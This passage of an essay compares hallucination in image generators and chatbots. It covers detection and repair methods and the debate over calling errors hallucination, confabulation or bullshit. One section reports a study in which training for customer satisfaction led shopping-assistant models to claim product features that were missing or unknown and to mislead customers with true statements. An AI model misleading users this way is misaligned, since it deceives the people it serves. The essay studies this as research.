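Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, proposed a different warning sign, a high local intrinsic dimension. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, but photographs of hands vary in far fewer ways, such as skin tone, lighting and pose. The local intrinsic dimension of a generated picture is the number of independent small changes that, according to the model, would turn it into another acceptable picture. They hypothesise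 that this dimension is too high in faulty pictures. For a six-fingered hand, the model may treat the number of fingers as something that can vary, like skin tone.

They estimate the dimension by adding a little noise ε to the finished picture and asking the model to predict it:

dimension ≈ average of ‖ε − predicted ε‖²

The model can identify noise and predict it accurately if the noise changes the picture in a way that acceptable pictures never vary, but it cannot distinguish a change such as slightly darker skin from ordinary variation. Each direction of ordinary variation therefore adds about 1 to the average squared error, so the total is roughly the number of these directions.

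Sobieski and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension with two other measures on 128 generated hands that a person had marked as correct or faulty. One was trajectory variance, for which they picked the best range of steps. The other was the closest image equivalent of asking a chatbot the same question again. They regenerated each picture 32 times, changing the starting noise very slightly each time, and measured how much the finished pictures differed. Intrinsic dimension separated correct hands from faulty ones best, followed by the spread of the repeated pictures, which did slightly better than trajectory variance.

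None of the three worked nearly as well elsewhere. The table gives their AUROC on four other data sets.

| Data | Trajectory variance | Spread after changing the noise | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The last row, where trajectory variance has an AUROC of 0.58, is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on shapes. That filter removed 95% of the faulty pictures and kept 95% of the good ones, which requires an AUROC of at least 0.90. The two teams trained different models and also defined faults differently. Aithal and colleagues counted repeated shapes, while Sobieski and colleagues counted misplaced shapes and pictures with more than three shapes. Because its performance depends this much on the setup, trajectory variance can't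 yet be considered a general sign of faulty images, let alone one shared with text.

Sobieski and colleagues nevertheless argue that inflated dimension is the main source of the instability behind these faults. They tested this by lowering the dimension while the picture forms, a method they call Intrinsic Quenching. In a few late denoising steps, they replace the score s(x_t) with

s(x_t) − λ · ∇(estimated dimension)

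which pushes the picture towards versions that can vary in fewer ways. The number λ sets the strength of the push. Pictures whose dimension is already low are left alone, because without this exception the method squeezed good samples too close to the centres of their clusters.

Two people judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each one. Quenching reduced the share of faulty hands from 29.3% to 9.0%, faulty digits from 37.3% to 10.2%, faulty shapes from 25.8% to 9.4% and faulty human faces from 8.2% to 4.2%. The change for animal faces, from 6.9% to 5.9%, was within the margin of error. Generating hands took almost seven times as long with quenching, but a faster version added about a third to the time and reduced the share of faulty hands to 13.5%.

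The large reductions do not show that dimension is the cause, because quenching would work even if the cause were mode interpolation. Sobieski and colleagues prove that lowering the dimension also moves a picture towards a peak in the model's probability, which is what anyone who blames mode interpolation would recommend.

It also had a smaller effect on a large generator, Stable Diffusion XL. With one carefully chosen prompt for a hand, it reduced the share of faulty pictures from 77.1% to 53.1%. Different pictures needed different settings. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that a correct hand in front of a patterned background may have as high a dimension as a faulty hand in front of a plain one.

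### What instability reveals

Semantic entropy, the repeated hand pictures and one of Hansen and Wang's measurements for world models all rely on disagreement between runs. This similarity is only weak evidence of a shared cause. Weather forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, whether they are forecasting a storm or a heatwave. Disagreement shows that random choices affected the output. In a chatbot, this may happen because it lacks a fact, and in an image generator because a blurred score left the picture between two clusters.

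The comparison also has to ignore harmless differences, which is much easier for text. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but the measure based on repeated hand pictures counts changes in skin tone as well as in the number of fingers. Sobieski and colleagues give this as a reason why it did worse than intrinsic dimension. A closer equivalent to semantic entropy would compare only the number of fingers, but a program that could count them reliably would find the sixth finger in the original picture, without needing repeated pictures.

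Semantic entropy should transfer more easily to fabrications in images. If a generator made five clips of the Glenfinnan Viaduct, with two tracks in three clips and one track in the other two, the entropy of the number of tracks would be 0.67. A viewer who had never seen the bridge would have reason to doubt all five clips, as they would doubt a chatbot that gave two different birthdays for the same person. This check is possible for both words and pixels when the question has one right answer.

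None of these comparisons can detect an error that a model repeats in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy does not help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data. In an extreme example from video, the blue ball in Kang and colleagues' study turned into a square every time. Errors that a model repeats less consistently often go undetected too. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all five samples will agree on it in about 59% of tests (0.9⁵).

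Fabrications in long answers can also become harder to detect as the answer continues. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared 2,858 false claims that started a run of false claims with 10,900 that came directly after another false claim, all from four Qwen3 models. Average semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was 28% to 34% lower for the claims that followed another false one. For example, a chatbot might invent an employer for someone and then describe the person's job there. The invented employer would make the next details easier to predict, so the model would seem more certain even though those details are just as false.

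Activation probes do not rely on disagreement, so they can in principle catch repeated errors. Esmati and colleagues' classifier for impossible videos shows that a similar method can work outside text. However, each probe was trained on its own labelled examples, and two classifiers can succeed by detecting different patterns. A better test would take a model that produces both text and pictures and train a probe only on its false sentences. If the probe also picked out pictures with malformed hands, the two kinds of error would share something inside the model. If it picked out only pictures with wrong facts, such as a viaduct with the wrong number of tracks, that would suggest that the errors divide by content.

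### Declining to answer, or to draw

Liu and colleagues sort remedies by what they change. Retrieval changes the information available to the model, abstention changes what it asserts, and better training changes its internal representation of the world. A remedy can therefore help with one kind of error and do nothing for another, even within one medium.

A detector lets a text model abstain. Farquhar and colleagues found that refusing questions with high semantic entropy made a chatbot's remaining answers more accurate. Obeso and colleagues showed, as a proof of concept, that a probe can stop an answer partway through when the risk of fabrication rises. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which a model's internal activity predicted whether its answer would be correct before it wrote anything, so a system could decline at the start.

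An image generator can withhold a picture, as the trajectory-variance filter does, but it would normally make another one straight away. A filter for faulty hands is therefore closer to quality control in a factory than to saying "I don't know". If 29.3% of a generator's hands are faulty and a perfect detector rejects them, the generator needs an average of only 1.4 attempts to produce a good one. Trying again would not help a chatbot with a birthday it doesn't know, because random guesses would take an average of 365 attempts to hit the right date and the chatbot would have no way to tell when it had done so.

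Leaving part of a picture blank makes sense only for some errors. A generator that lacks information about the Glenfinnan Viaduct could leave the track bed unfinished, hide it behind trees or add a note that the number of tracks is a guess. Each of these would count as abstention, because the user might not know the answer either. Leaving a blank patch where a hand's fingers should be would be another failure, because the user already knows how many fingers to expect and wants the generator to draw them. The image studies discussed here tested ways to reject or correct whole pictures, so they did not measure how well partial abstention would work.

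### Supplying the missing facts

Retrieval gives a language model relevant documents before it answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it for medicine because a system can write its answer from approved sources and refuse to answer when those sources contain no evidence. Retrieval from a library catalogue would have given the chatbots the title of Kalai's dissertation, but retrieval would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since the word was already in the question.

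An image generator could use a search engine in the same way, by adding a written fact to the prompt or by consulting a photograph. This is the obvious remedy for the second track at Glenfinnan. The closest measured evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that results improved when a language model rewrote the prompts. However, rewriting also improved results on text, counting and physics, so the gain does not show how much looking things up would help on its own.

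Sobieski and colleagues ran what amounts to a small test of whether retrieval would help with hands. Their prompt for Stable Diffusion XL asked for "five fingers in total" and listed all five by name, yet 77.1% of the pictures had a faulty hand. That rate is not typical, since they chose the prompt partly because it produced clear faults. But the result shows that a generator can be given the relevant fact and still get the hand wrong, so retrieving the sentence "a hand has five fingers" would have added nothing.

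A photograph might help more than a sentence, because it shows how the fingers fit together. But a system can misread its input, as Hansen and Wang's model did with the unfamiliar mazes.

### Steering the output while it forms

Dynamic Guidance, the method that Triaridis and colleagues developed for diffusion models, tries to push a picture out of the gap between clusters. At each denoising step, a classifier decides which class the unfinished picture most resembles. The system then uses the adjusted score

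s(x_t) + λ · ∇ log p(c* | x_t)

where c* is the most likely class at that step and λ sets the strength of the push. Older guidance methods fix the class at the start, which can drag a picture a long way if its initial noise suits a different class. Dynamic Guidance can switch to another class as the picture develops.

Triaridis and colleagues report that Dynamic Guidance removed 74% of the errors in pictures that should contain only one type of shape, and 73% in pictures that should not repeat a shape. Guidance with a fixed class removed 11% of the first kind of error and slightly increased the second. For hands, the classes were the palm and the back of each hand. Dynamic Guidance removed 45% of the faulty hands, compared with 18% for a fixed class. It helped with hands that had two thumbs, which could be a blend of two classes. It also helped with hands that had five fingers but no thumb,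 which could not be explained as a blend.

They also adapted the idea to prompts. "A horse in a field" does not specify what the horse is doing, so the generator may blend several poses and add an extra leg. A language model first wrote more specific versions of the prompt, such as a galloping horse and one lying down. As the picture formed, a second model chose the version that matched it best, or kept the original prompt if the picture was still too noisy to judge. In a study with 18 participants, this reduced the share of pictures that they considered faulty from 52.7% to 45.3%. The method reduces variety, because it can favour classes that the classifier recognizes easily.

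An independent test found a less consistent benefit. Sobieski and colleagues trained new classifiers and tuned the settings. Dynamic Guidance reduced faulty digits from 37.3% to 23.6%, but it did not reduce faulty hands (29.3% without it, 29.7% with it). They used a different image model and were testing a rival method, so their result does not refute the original one. But the 45% reduction may not carry over even from one hand generator to another.

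Pushing an output towards the nearest cluster of real examples would not correct a false birthday, because a wrong date such as "3 July" is already an ordinary birthday. Making the language model favour its most probable date would only make it repeat the same wrong answer, which would reduce semantic entropy to zero and remove the warning sign.

Text does have a remedy that looks similar from the outside. Chakrabarti used a stronger language model to guide a weaker one as it wrote. For each candidate token x, the method calculates

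δ(x) = log p_weak(x) − log p_strong(x)

which shows how much more probable the token is under the weaker model. When the two models diverge too far, the method favours tokens whose δ is close to the average, without changing that average. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. Applying it only between one false claim and the next still prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on fabrications.

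Both methods use a second network to adjust the output without retraining the generator. The classifier in Dynamic Guidance only has to distinguish the kinds of picture that exist, while the stronger language model in the other method also supplies knowledge of the world. If a person's birthday were missing from both language models' training data, a date they agreed on could still be wrong.

### Training on more examples

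Better training coverage looks like the best candidate for a shared remedy because it reduces errors in every medium, but its benefits don't always extend beyond the examples added. More examples can help a video model generate combinations of objects it has never seen, while adding people's birthdays to a language model's training data helps it only with the birthdays of those people.

Training examples that contain errors can make hallucination worse. Aithal and colleagues repeatedly trained new image models on the output of earlier ones, and the share of pictures that repeated a shape grew rapidly with each generation. On the grid of 25 clusters, the samples had almost merged into a single cluster by the twentieth generation. Removing suspect pictures with the trajectory-variance filter slowed this decline. More data therefore doesn't necessarily improve coverage if the added examples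 contain the error.

Training on more good examples reduces hallucination in text, image and video generation, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause, because almost anything that learns from examples improves with more good ones.

| Remedy | Fabrication, such as a birthday or the second track | Artifact, such as an extra finger | Prompt mismatch, such as 18 raccoons instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
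| Abstention | Suitable if the system can detect that it lacks the fact | Filtering removed 80% of faulty hands in one study; a new attempt is usually better than a refusal | A checker can reject the picture and ask for another |
| Supplying facts | Suitable if a source contains the answer | Naming all five fingers still left 77.1% of hands faulty in one test | Helps if the generator failed to work out what to draw |
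| Dynamic Guidance | No way to supply a missing fact | 45% fewer faulty hands in one test, no improvement in another | Not designed for this |
| Intrinsic Quenching | No way to supply a missing fact | Faulty hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0% | Not designed for this |
| Wider training coverage | Helps with the facts added | Can also improve cases not in the training data | Likely to help with unfamiliar requests |

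### What a failed transfer proves

The table divides more clearly by type of error than by medium, but a remedy can fail to transfer even when the causes are the same, because it may have nothing to act on in the other medium. Intrinsic Quenching needs a score, which an ordinary chatbot does not calculate, so its absence from text is not evidence about why chatbots fabricate. Similarly, a chatbot and an image generator could both make errors because they lack the same fact about Glenfinnan. Training the chatbot to abstain would not help the image generator, which has no ready-made way to indicate that a fact is missing.

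One cause can also require different fixes within a single system. Sobieski and colleagues believe that excess dimension explains all the faulty hands from Stable Diffusion XL, yet they found no single setting that corrected every picture. If they are right, the need for different settings reflects differences between the pictures, such as their backgrounds. Critics could reply that the researchers have not identified a single cause if each picture needs a new setting. More evidence of what determines the right setting would help settle this.

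When a remedy reduces one error but not another, the result is more informative if both errors come from the same system and the remedy can act on both. Researchers could run such a test by generating the Glenfinnan clip many times from the original prompt, and many times from the same prompt with an added statement that the viaduct has one track and every carriage is rigid. If the second track became rare but the carriages bent as often as before, a lack of information would explain the track but not the bending. If both errors became rarer, that would be evidence for a common cause, although the longer prompt might also have helped in some other way. Generating a third set of clips with an equally long but irrelevant description added to the prompt would help rule that out.

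## Choosing between hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

People who hallucinate perceive something that is not there. People who confabulate fill a gap in their memory without noticing, and people who bullshit talk without caring whether what they say is true. Applying one of these words to a generator is a guess about what went wrong, and it could be right for some kinds of error but not others.

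In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that a metaphor can fail in three ways. The two things it compares may be too different, it may be unclear how their parts correspond, or people may understand the supposedly familiar thing no better than the unfamiliar one. They reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" on these grounds and prefer to call an output "inaccurate" or "wrong". They discuss only text, but say the same points apply, with suitable changes, to systems that also handle images and video. That claim needs checking, because an invented birthday and a malformed hand seem to have different causes.

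### Perceiving something that is not there

In medicine, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. It can be a symptom of schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, but healthy people have hallucinations too, for example after a bereavement.

Pantsar and Fabry object mainly that a chatbot, as far as anyone knows, has no perceptual experiences, so it cannot have false ones. They add that producing sentences is a kind of action, so perception is the wrong comparison. Researchers also disagree about which human experiences count as hallucinations.

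In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination" for a different reason, which is that it wrongly suggests a breakdown. When Macbeth sees a dagger floating towards him, his eyesight, which normally connects him to the world, has failed. They argue that a chatbot does nothing unusual when it gives a false answer, because it is only ever trying to produce humanlike text.

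The term "hallucination" seems to fit diffusion models better, but it doesn't explain their errors. A diffusion model learns from real pictures hidden under noise and then treats pure static the same way, rather like a person who sees a face in a cloud. It produces every picture like this, whether a hand comes out correct or with six fingers.

The medical meaning of "hallucination" fits best when a system receives visual input. A model that describes a photograph and mentions a clock that isn't there has, loosely speaking, perceived something without a stimulus. Hansen and Wang's world model received a picture of a new maze and drew the walls of an old one. A psychiatrist might call that an illusion, since the model misread something that was present. Sora made the Glenfinnan clip from a written prompt, so it had no view of the bridge to misperceive.

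Some critics object to the word "hallucination" for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Aarhus University's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* summarizes an argument that the term is potentially stigmatizing, and that narrower labels such as "hasty generalization" would also help people work out what causes the errors. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share the concern about stigma in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* and prefer "AI misinformation".

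The usual defence is that "hallucination" is now a technical term, which people can use without taking it literally, just as they can talk about a computer virus without thinking it is alive. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that academics and the public now commonly understand the word, although one of the doctors it quotes thinks people should abandon it. Pantsar and Fabry point out that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that the word could make the model seem human, but used it anyway.

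*New sources of inaccuracy* also keeps the term, in order to distinguish falsehoods produced by systems that cannot intend to deceive from misinformation caused by human mistakes. It opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The category is useful, but the medical comparison doesn't fit this example, because the bees were in the source. The system had a stimulus and misinterpreted a joke.

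"Hallucination" is a familiar word without a settled definition. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) found little agreement on what characterizes an AI hallucination, and hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* calls the existing definitions inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Liu and colleagues' formal definition could fix that, but it leaves out perception altogether to do so. "Hallucination" can therefore remain in use as a label, even though it poorly explains most of the errors it covers.

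### Filling a gap in memory

People who confabulate give an account that is inaccurate or poorly supported, and they sincerely believe it. Some people with Anton's syndrome, for example, have lost their sight but insist they can see. Confabulation also occurs in dementia, in young children, and in healthy adults whom researchers ask to explain their decisions.

In *Hallucination or Confabulation*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that a more precise metaphor would help researchers and the public understand language models. "Confabulation" has the advantage of not implying sensory experience. The journalist Benj Edwards made a similar case earlier that year, arguing that a chatbot fills gaps creatively.

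Beren Millidge's version, in *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), comes closest to a theory of the cause. It compares chatbots with split-brain patients, in whom the two halves of the brain can no longer communicate. If an experimenter prompts one half to do something, the other half doesn't know about the prompt, and the patient may invent an elaborate reason for the action. A language model is in a similar position when it lacks a fact. The actual fact normally came next in its training text, so the model has learned to continue with something that looks like a fact. His explanation anticipates part of what Kalai and colleagues later worked out mathematically.

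*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist* goes further and treats gap-filling as a useful ability that people and language models share. People use it to perceive, remember and communicate when information is incomplete. On this view, fabrication is a by-product of the ability that lets a model answer questions it has never seen in exactly that form.

The word "confabulation" is hard to apply to chatbots because it implies a gap in memory, and only something with a memory can have one. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) defends the word but also says that language models do not work from declarative memories. These include episodic memories of events a person has lived through and semantic memories of facts, such as the capital of France. Pantsar and Fabry focus on episodic memory. In one standard definition, people confabulate when they seem to remember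 an experience that has no real connection to their past, and a chatbot has no personal past. People also confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and nobody has shown that chatbots do this.

This objection works for events but is weaker for facts. Someone who misremembers a colleague's birthday isn't reliving an experience either. A language model can answer many factual questions without a search, so its training must have stored the answers in some form. That store is enough like a memory for gaps in it to matter. The gap theory also predicts that fabrications should be common on topics where most facts appear only once in the training data, and this has largely held up.

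The theory fails for other errors in text, including two that didn't involve forgetting. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though the word was in the prompt, and the summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London misused names and titles from the article.

"Confabulation" suits the second track at Glenfinnan, because the generator probably lacked the information that the bridge has only one. It also suits a video model that has to show an unfamiliar room behind a door in a game. It does not suit the malformed hands, because the model that Aithal and colleagues trained had plenty of information about fingers. The word would explain nothing if it covered everything a network has to draw, since every pixel would then count as a gap to fill.

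Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, use "confabulation" more narrowly, for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, for instance with the random seed. This definition would cover many six-fingered hands, since a different seed often gives five fingers, but not a false claim that a model repeats every time. A psychiatrist and an engineer using the word would therefore group the errors differently.

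### Talking without regard for truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in an essay first published in 1986 that liars care about the truth because they want to hide it, while bullshitters pay no attention to it. He therefore called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town's residents that its people make it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, or even whether the audience believes it, so long as the remark seems sincere.

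Bullshit can be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt, who writes that bullshitters need not deceive anyone about the facts or their own beliefs, but do hide what they are up to.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They separate two strands in Frankfurt's account. Any utterance by a speaker who is indifferent to its truth is bullshit in the general sense. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit if not.

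Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they must reflect what its designers built it to do, which is to continue a text in a likely and convincing way. Likely text is often true, but only as a side effect. Rocks have no intention of telling the truth either, but Hicks and colleagues exclude them because rocks don't produce sentences that look like statements of fact.

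Their case for hard bullshit is more tentative. Developers refined ChatGPT through a process resembling artificial selection, and one can describe the result as having the goal of seeming like a normal conversation partner, which misleads people about what kind of thing they are talking to. They add that a student who hands in a chatbot's essay without caring whether it is accurate is a bullshitter, whether or not the chatbot is one.

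It follows that a chatbot's correct answers are also bullshit, because they come from the same process as the false ones. Hicks and colleagues regard this as a strength of the term, because "hallucination" and "confabulation" both suggest that something special happens when an answer is false, and so encourage people to trust the chatbot's other answers.

Hicks and colleagues think the choice of term matters because investors, policymakers and the public rely on metaphors when they lack technical knowledge. They argue that "hallucination" could feed hype, let companies blame a model for their own product's faults, and lead engineers to the wrong remedy. If a system misperceives the world, the obvious remedy is to give it better sources. They doubt this would work, since a chatbot would use the sources only to make its text more convincing.

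That last prediction now looks wrong, because retrieval helps a great deal with factual questions. The argument from design also describes pretraining better than the later stages. Developers guide those stages with tests that reward correct answers, so they care about truth, but they are indifferent between a wrong answer and "I don't know". This indifference is narrower than the one Hicks and colleagues claim, but it is the kind that leads models to invent birthdays.

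### Whether bullshit needs a speaker

Many replies point out that Frankfurt was describing people. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit* argues that the concept does not apply to a system that isn't an agent. Pantsar and Fabry find the same fault in both versions of the argument. They say that even soft bullshit, as Hicks and colleagues define it, presupposes a speaker with an agenda. The argument for hard bullshit, they say, shifts from having intentions to seeming to have them, and from the chatbot to its developers, though nobody has shown that the developers wish to deceive.

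Fisher accepts that indifference could simply mean having no attitude at all, but thinks the deeper problem is that a system has to say something before it can be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by how a system works rather than by a speaker's attitude. A system does it if it answers a request for facts without first assessing whether the content is true.

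Two answers from ChatGPT illustrate the difference. In October 2023 Fisher asked it about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992 and said Major emerged from the pond soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same question by saying there was no record of the event. Other users still got false stories, so the improvement may not have been reliable, but the November answer shows what a system that checks its claims would do.

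On Fisher's definition, a chatbot that checks its answers is not bullshitting, even if the answer is false or the source is bad. The story about microscopic bees would then be something like an honest mistake, because the system relied on a source. This definition is more useful to an engineer than one that covers every output, but the word "assessed" is a weakness. If a network's internal activity distinguishes known from unknown names but that signal doesn't affect the answer, it isn't clear whether the system has assessed anything.

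*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes "bullshit without bullshitter", a way of producing assertions that rewards them for appearing convincing whether or not they are accurate. This seems the best answer to the objection about agents, because anyone can examine what a training process rewards without settling whether a model has a mind.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, thinks that earlier replies, including Fisher's and one by Gunkel and Coghlan, did not fully address Hicks and colleagues' argument on its own terms. Routledge argues that Hicks and colleagues' critique has implausible implications, and draws on philosophical theories of what a device is for. A chatbot's function does seem to be the right basis for settling the dispute. If developers choose between versions partly by how often the answers are right, then a chatbot's function is no longer only to sound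 human.

### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a number. They avoid the question of real minds by speaking of a model's "effective" beliefs and intentions. To measure a belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability p that it gives to the statement being true. They then look at whether the model claims in its actual answer that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The Bullshit Index is

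BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √(q(1 − q)).

μ₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements that it claims are true. The quantity r is a correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also asserts the third, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. A model that denies the first two and asserts the last two has an r of −0.99, so its index is again 0.01. This matches Frankfurt's distinction, because a consistent liar depends on the truth as closely as an honest speaker does.

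In the main experiment, a model worked as a shopping assistant and answered questions about whether a product had some feature. Liang and colleagues controlled what information the model had, and compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here rewarded answers that satisfied the customer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present.

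| What the assistant's notes said | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. The assistant's notes listed a different screen type for one television and no type for the other two. Before the training, Llama-2-7b reported exactly that. Afterwards, it answered that the two televisions with no listed screen type could have deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Customers liked such answers, and over 80% of the trained model's responses got the top rating.

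The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. They use the index to separate honest mistakes, in which a model repeats a false belief, from "bullshit hallucinations", in which it disregards its beliefs.

This is good evidence that a language model can be measurably indifferent to truth, and that this indifference is different from ignorance. It also counts against the claim that chatbots bullshit by nature. Both versions of the model predict words, yet training changed the index by more than a quarter of its range, so different training should be able to lower it.

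The measurement has several limitations. The probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer is a rough proxy for belief. The index is undefined for a model that says "true" every time, because there are no denials to average, yet such a model would be the clearest case of indifference. The two Llama models were small, and their training deliberately rewarded immediate satisfaction.

The highest figures in the study deserve the least weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987 on questions that put the models in various advisory and sales roles. Liang and colleagues used only scenarios in which the notes mentioned a drawback, so a well-informed model should have held much the same belief every time, but the index relies on a correlation, which requires beliefs to vary. The results also appear to contain an error, since they list a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini,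 which would give an index of 0.52, while an index of 0.952 requires −0.048.

The study also shows that "bullshit" covers more than fabrication. Besides unverified claims, Liang and colleagues looked for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser who mentions a fund's strong returns but omits its high risks is paltering. In the shopping experiment, the training made paltering more harmful to customers' decisions than unverified claims were. People wouldn't call a true statement a hallucination, so "bullshit" covers a danger that the other words don't. But people found bullshit hard to recognize. When human judges labelled examples, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

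### Confabulating or bullshitting about a birthday

The terms "confabulation" and "bullshit" imply different things about what happens inside a model when it invents a date. A person who confabulates doesn't notice that they lack a fact, while a person who bullshits may notice and carry on anyway. If a model's internal activity contains no sign that the fact is missing, confabulation is the better description.

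There is often an internal sign that a model lacks the answer, such as the signals for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found. A model that gives a low probability to every date and then states one without qualification resembles a bullshitter more than a patient who confabulates sincerely.

However, a system can contain information that doesn't reach the part producing the answer. In split-brain patients, the half of the brain that explains an action lacks access to the real reason for it, which is held in the other half. The signals for unfamiliar names did affect a chat model's refusals, so the connection exists in at least one model, though it may be weak. Other errors fit neither word. A chatbot that consistently repeats a popular misconception learned from its training text is simply mistaken.

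### Pictures that assert nothing

Frankfurt's idea of bullshit applies to statements made with indifference to their truth, and many pictures make no statement. Fisher suggests that a language model's output is true or false only when the user has asked for facts, so a story written on request is not bullshit. The same rule would exempt a picture of a dragon that a user requested. It would also exempt a six-fingered hand in a picture that somebody wanted as decoration, even though the hand is badly drawn.

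This changes when someone presents the picture as a record. If a user posts the Glenfinnan clip as footage of the real railway, it becomes a false claim about the bridge, because it shows a second track that the real bridge doesn't have. The user, who did not check, is then most naturally called the bullshitter. The generator, like a chatbot used for a careless student's essay, supplies something convincing, but little in its training depended on how many tracks this bridge has.

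Some systems are designed to produce records. Nuclear medicine scans, for example, show where a radioactive tracer has gone in a patient's body, and doctors act on them. If a program that cleans up faint scans adds a bright spot that looks like a tumour, the error matters, but "indifference to truth" may be the wrong description of it. If developers trained the program by penalizing every difference between its output and a better scan of the same patient, the whole training process was meant to make the output accurate, even though it failed here. By contrast, the sharp eyebrows in Baker and Kanade's enlarged faces came from other people, so the images would mislead a witness who took them for evidence.

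Even when a picture is presented as a record, bullshit does not explain its artifacts well. Bullshitters want to be convincing, and a sixth finger or a bending carriage makes a picture less convincing. A generator that aimed only to look plausible would have good reason to avoid such errors. The theory predicts errors that people fail to notice, such as a false date or an extra railway track, but it does not explain why a spoon jumps across a bowl of ketchup in a tenth of a second.

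In video, Esmati and colleagues' classifier comes closest to showing that a generator fails to use information it has encoded, but their results are correlational and do not establish this.

### Whether the word changes what people think

Almost everyone in this debate assumes the choice of word has consequences. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* says "hallucination" makes an error with an ordinary statistical explanation seem mysterious. Pantsar and Fabry worry that some people will take the metaphors literally and think chatbots have perceptions, beliefs or feelings. Hicks and colleagues expect a blunter word to lead to better policy.

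There is very little evidence for any of this. The closest experiment is by Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024). *Fakes of Varying Shades* tested how a warning affects people's judgement of text with different degrees of hallucination, but it did not test whether the warning's name for the error matters. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same errors under different names, and no study seems to have traced a policy decision to one of the words. Pantsar and Fabry cite no such study, although one would help their argument.

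Routledge reports evidence from education, where many teachers and universities are trying to reduce the harm from chatbots without banning them. According to Routledge, talk of bullshit undermines those efforts and hides possible benefits. If that is right, the word has a different effect from the one its advocates wanted.

An experiment should measure trust in correct answers as well as false ones. Hicks and colleagues want people to be wary of both. A reader who learned to distrust every answer equally would believe fewer invented birthdays, but would be no better at telling false answers from correct ones.

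The table takes each word in its ordinary or clinical sense and leaves aside the narrower technical definitions.

| Word | Implied cause | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system perceives something without a stimulus | An object that a model mentions but the photograph does not show; loosely, the walls of the wrong maze | An invented birthday; a six-fingered hand; the bending carriage |
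| Confabulation | The system fills a gap in what it has stored, with no intent to deceive | An invented birthday; the second track at Glenfinnan; an unfamiliar room in a game | The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK"; a six-fingered hand; the bending carriage |
| Bullshit | The system, or the person using it, is indifferent to whether a claim is true | A shopping assistant's claims about features missing from its notes; an invented birthday, if the model registers that it is guessing; the second track, if someone presents the clip as real footage | A misconception learned from training text; a six-fingered hand or the bending carriage, even in a supposed record |
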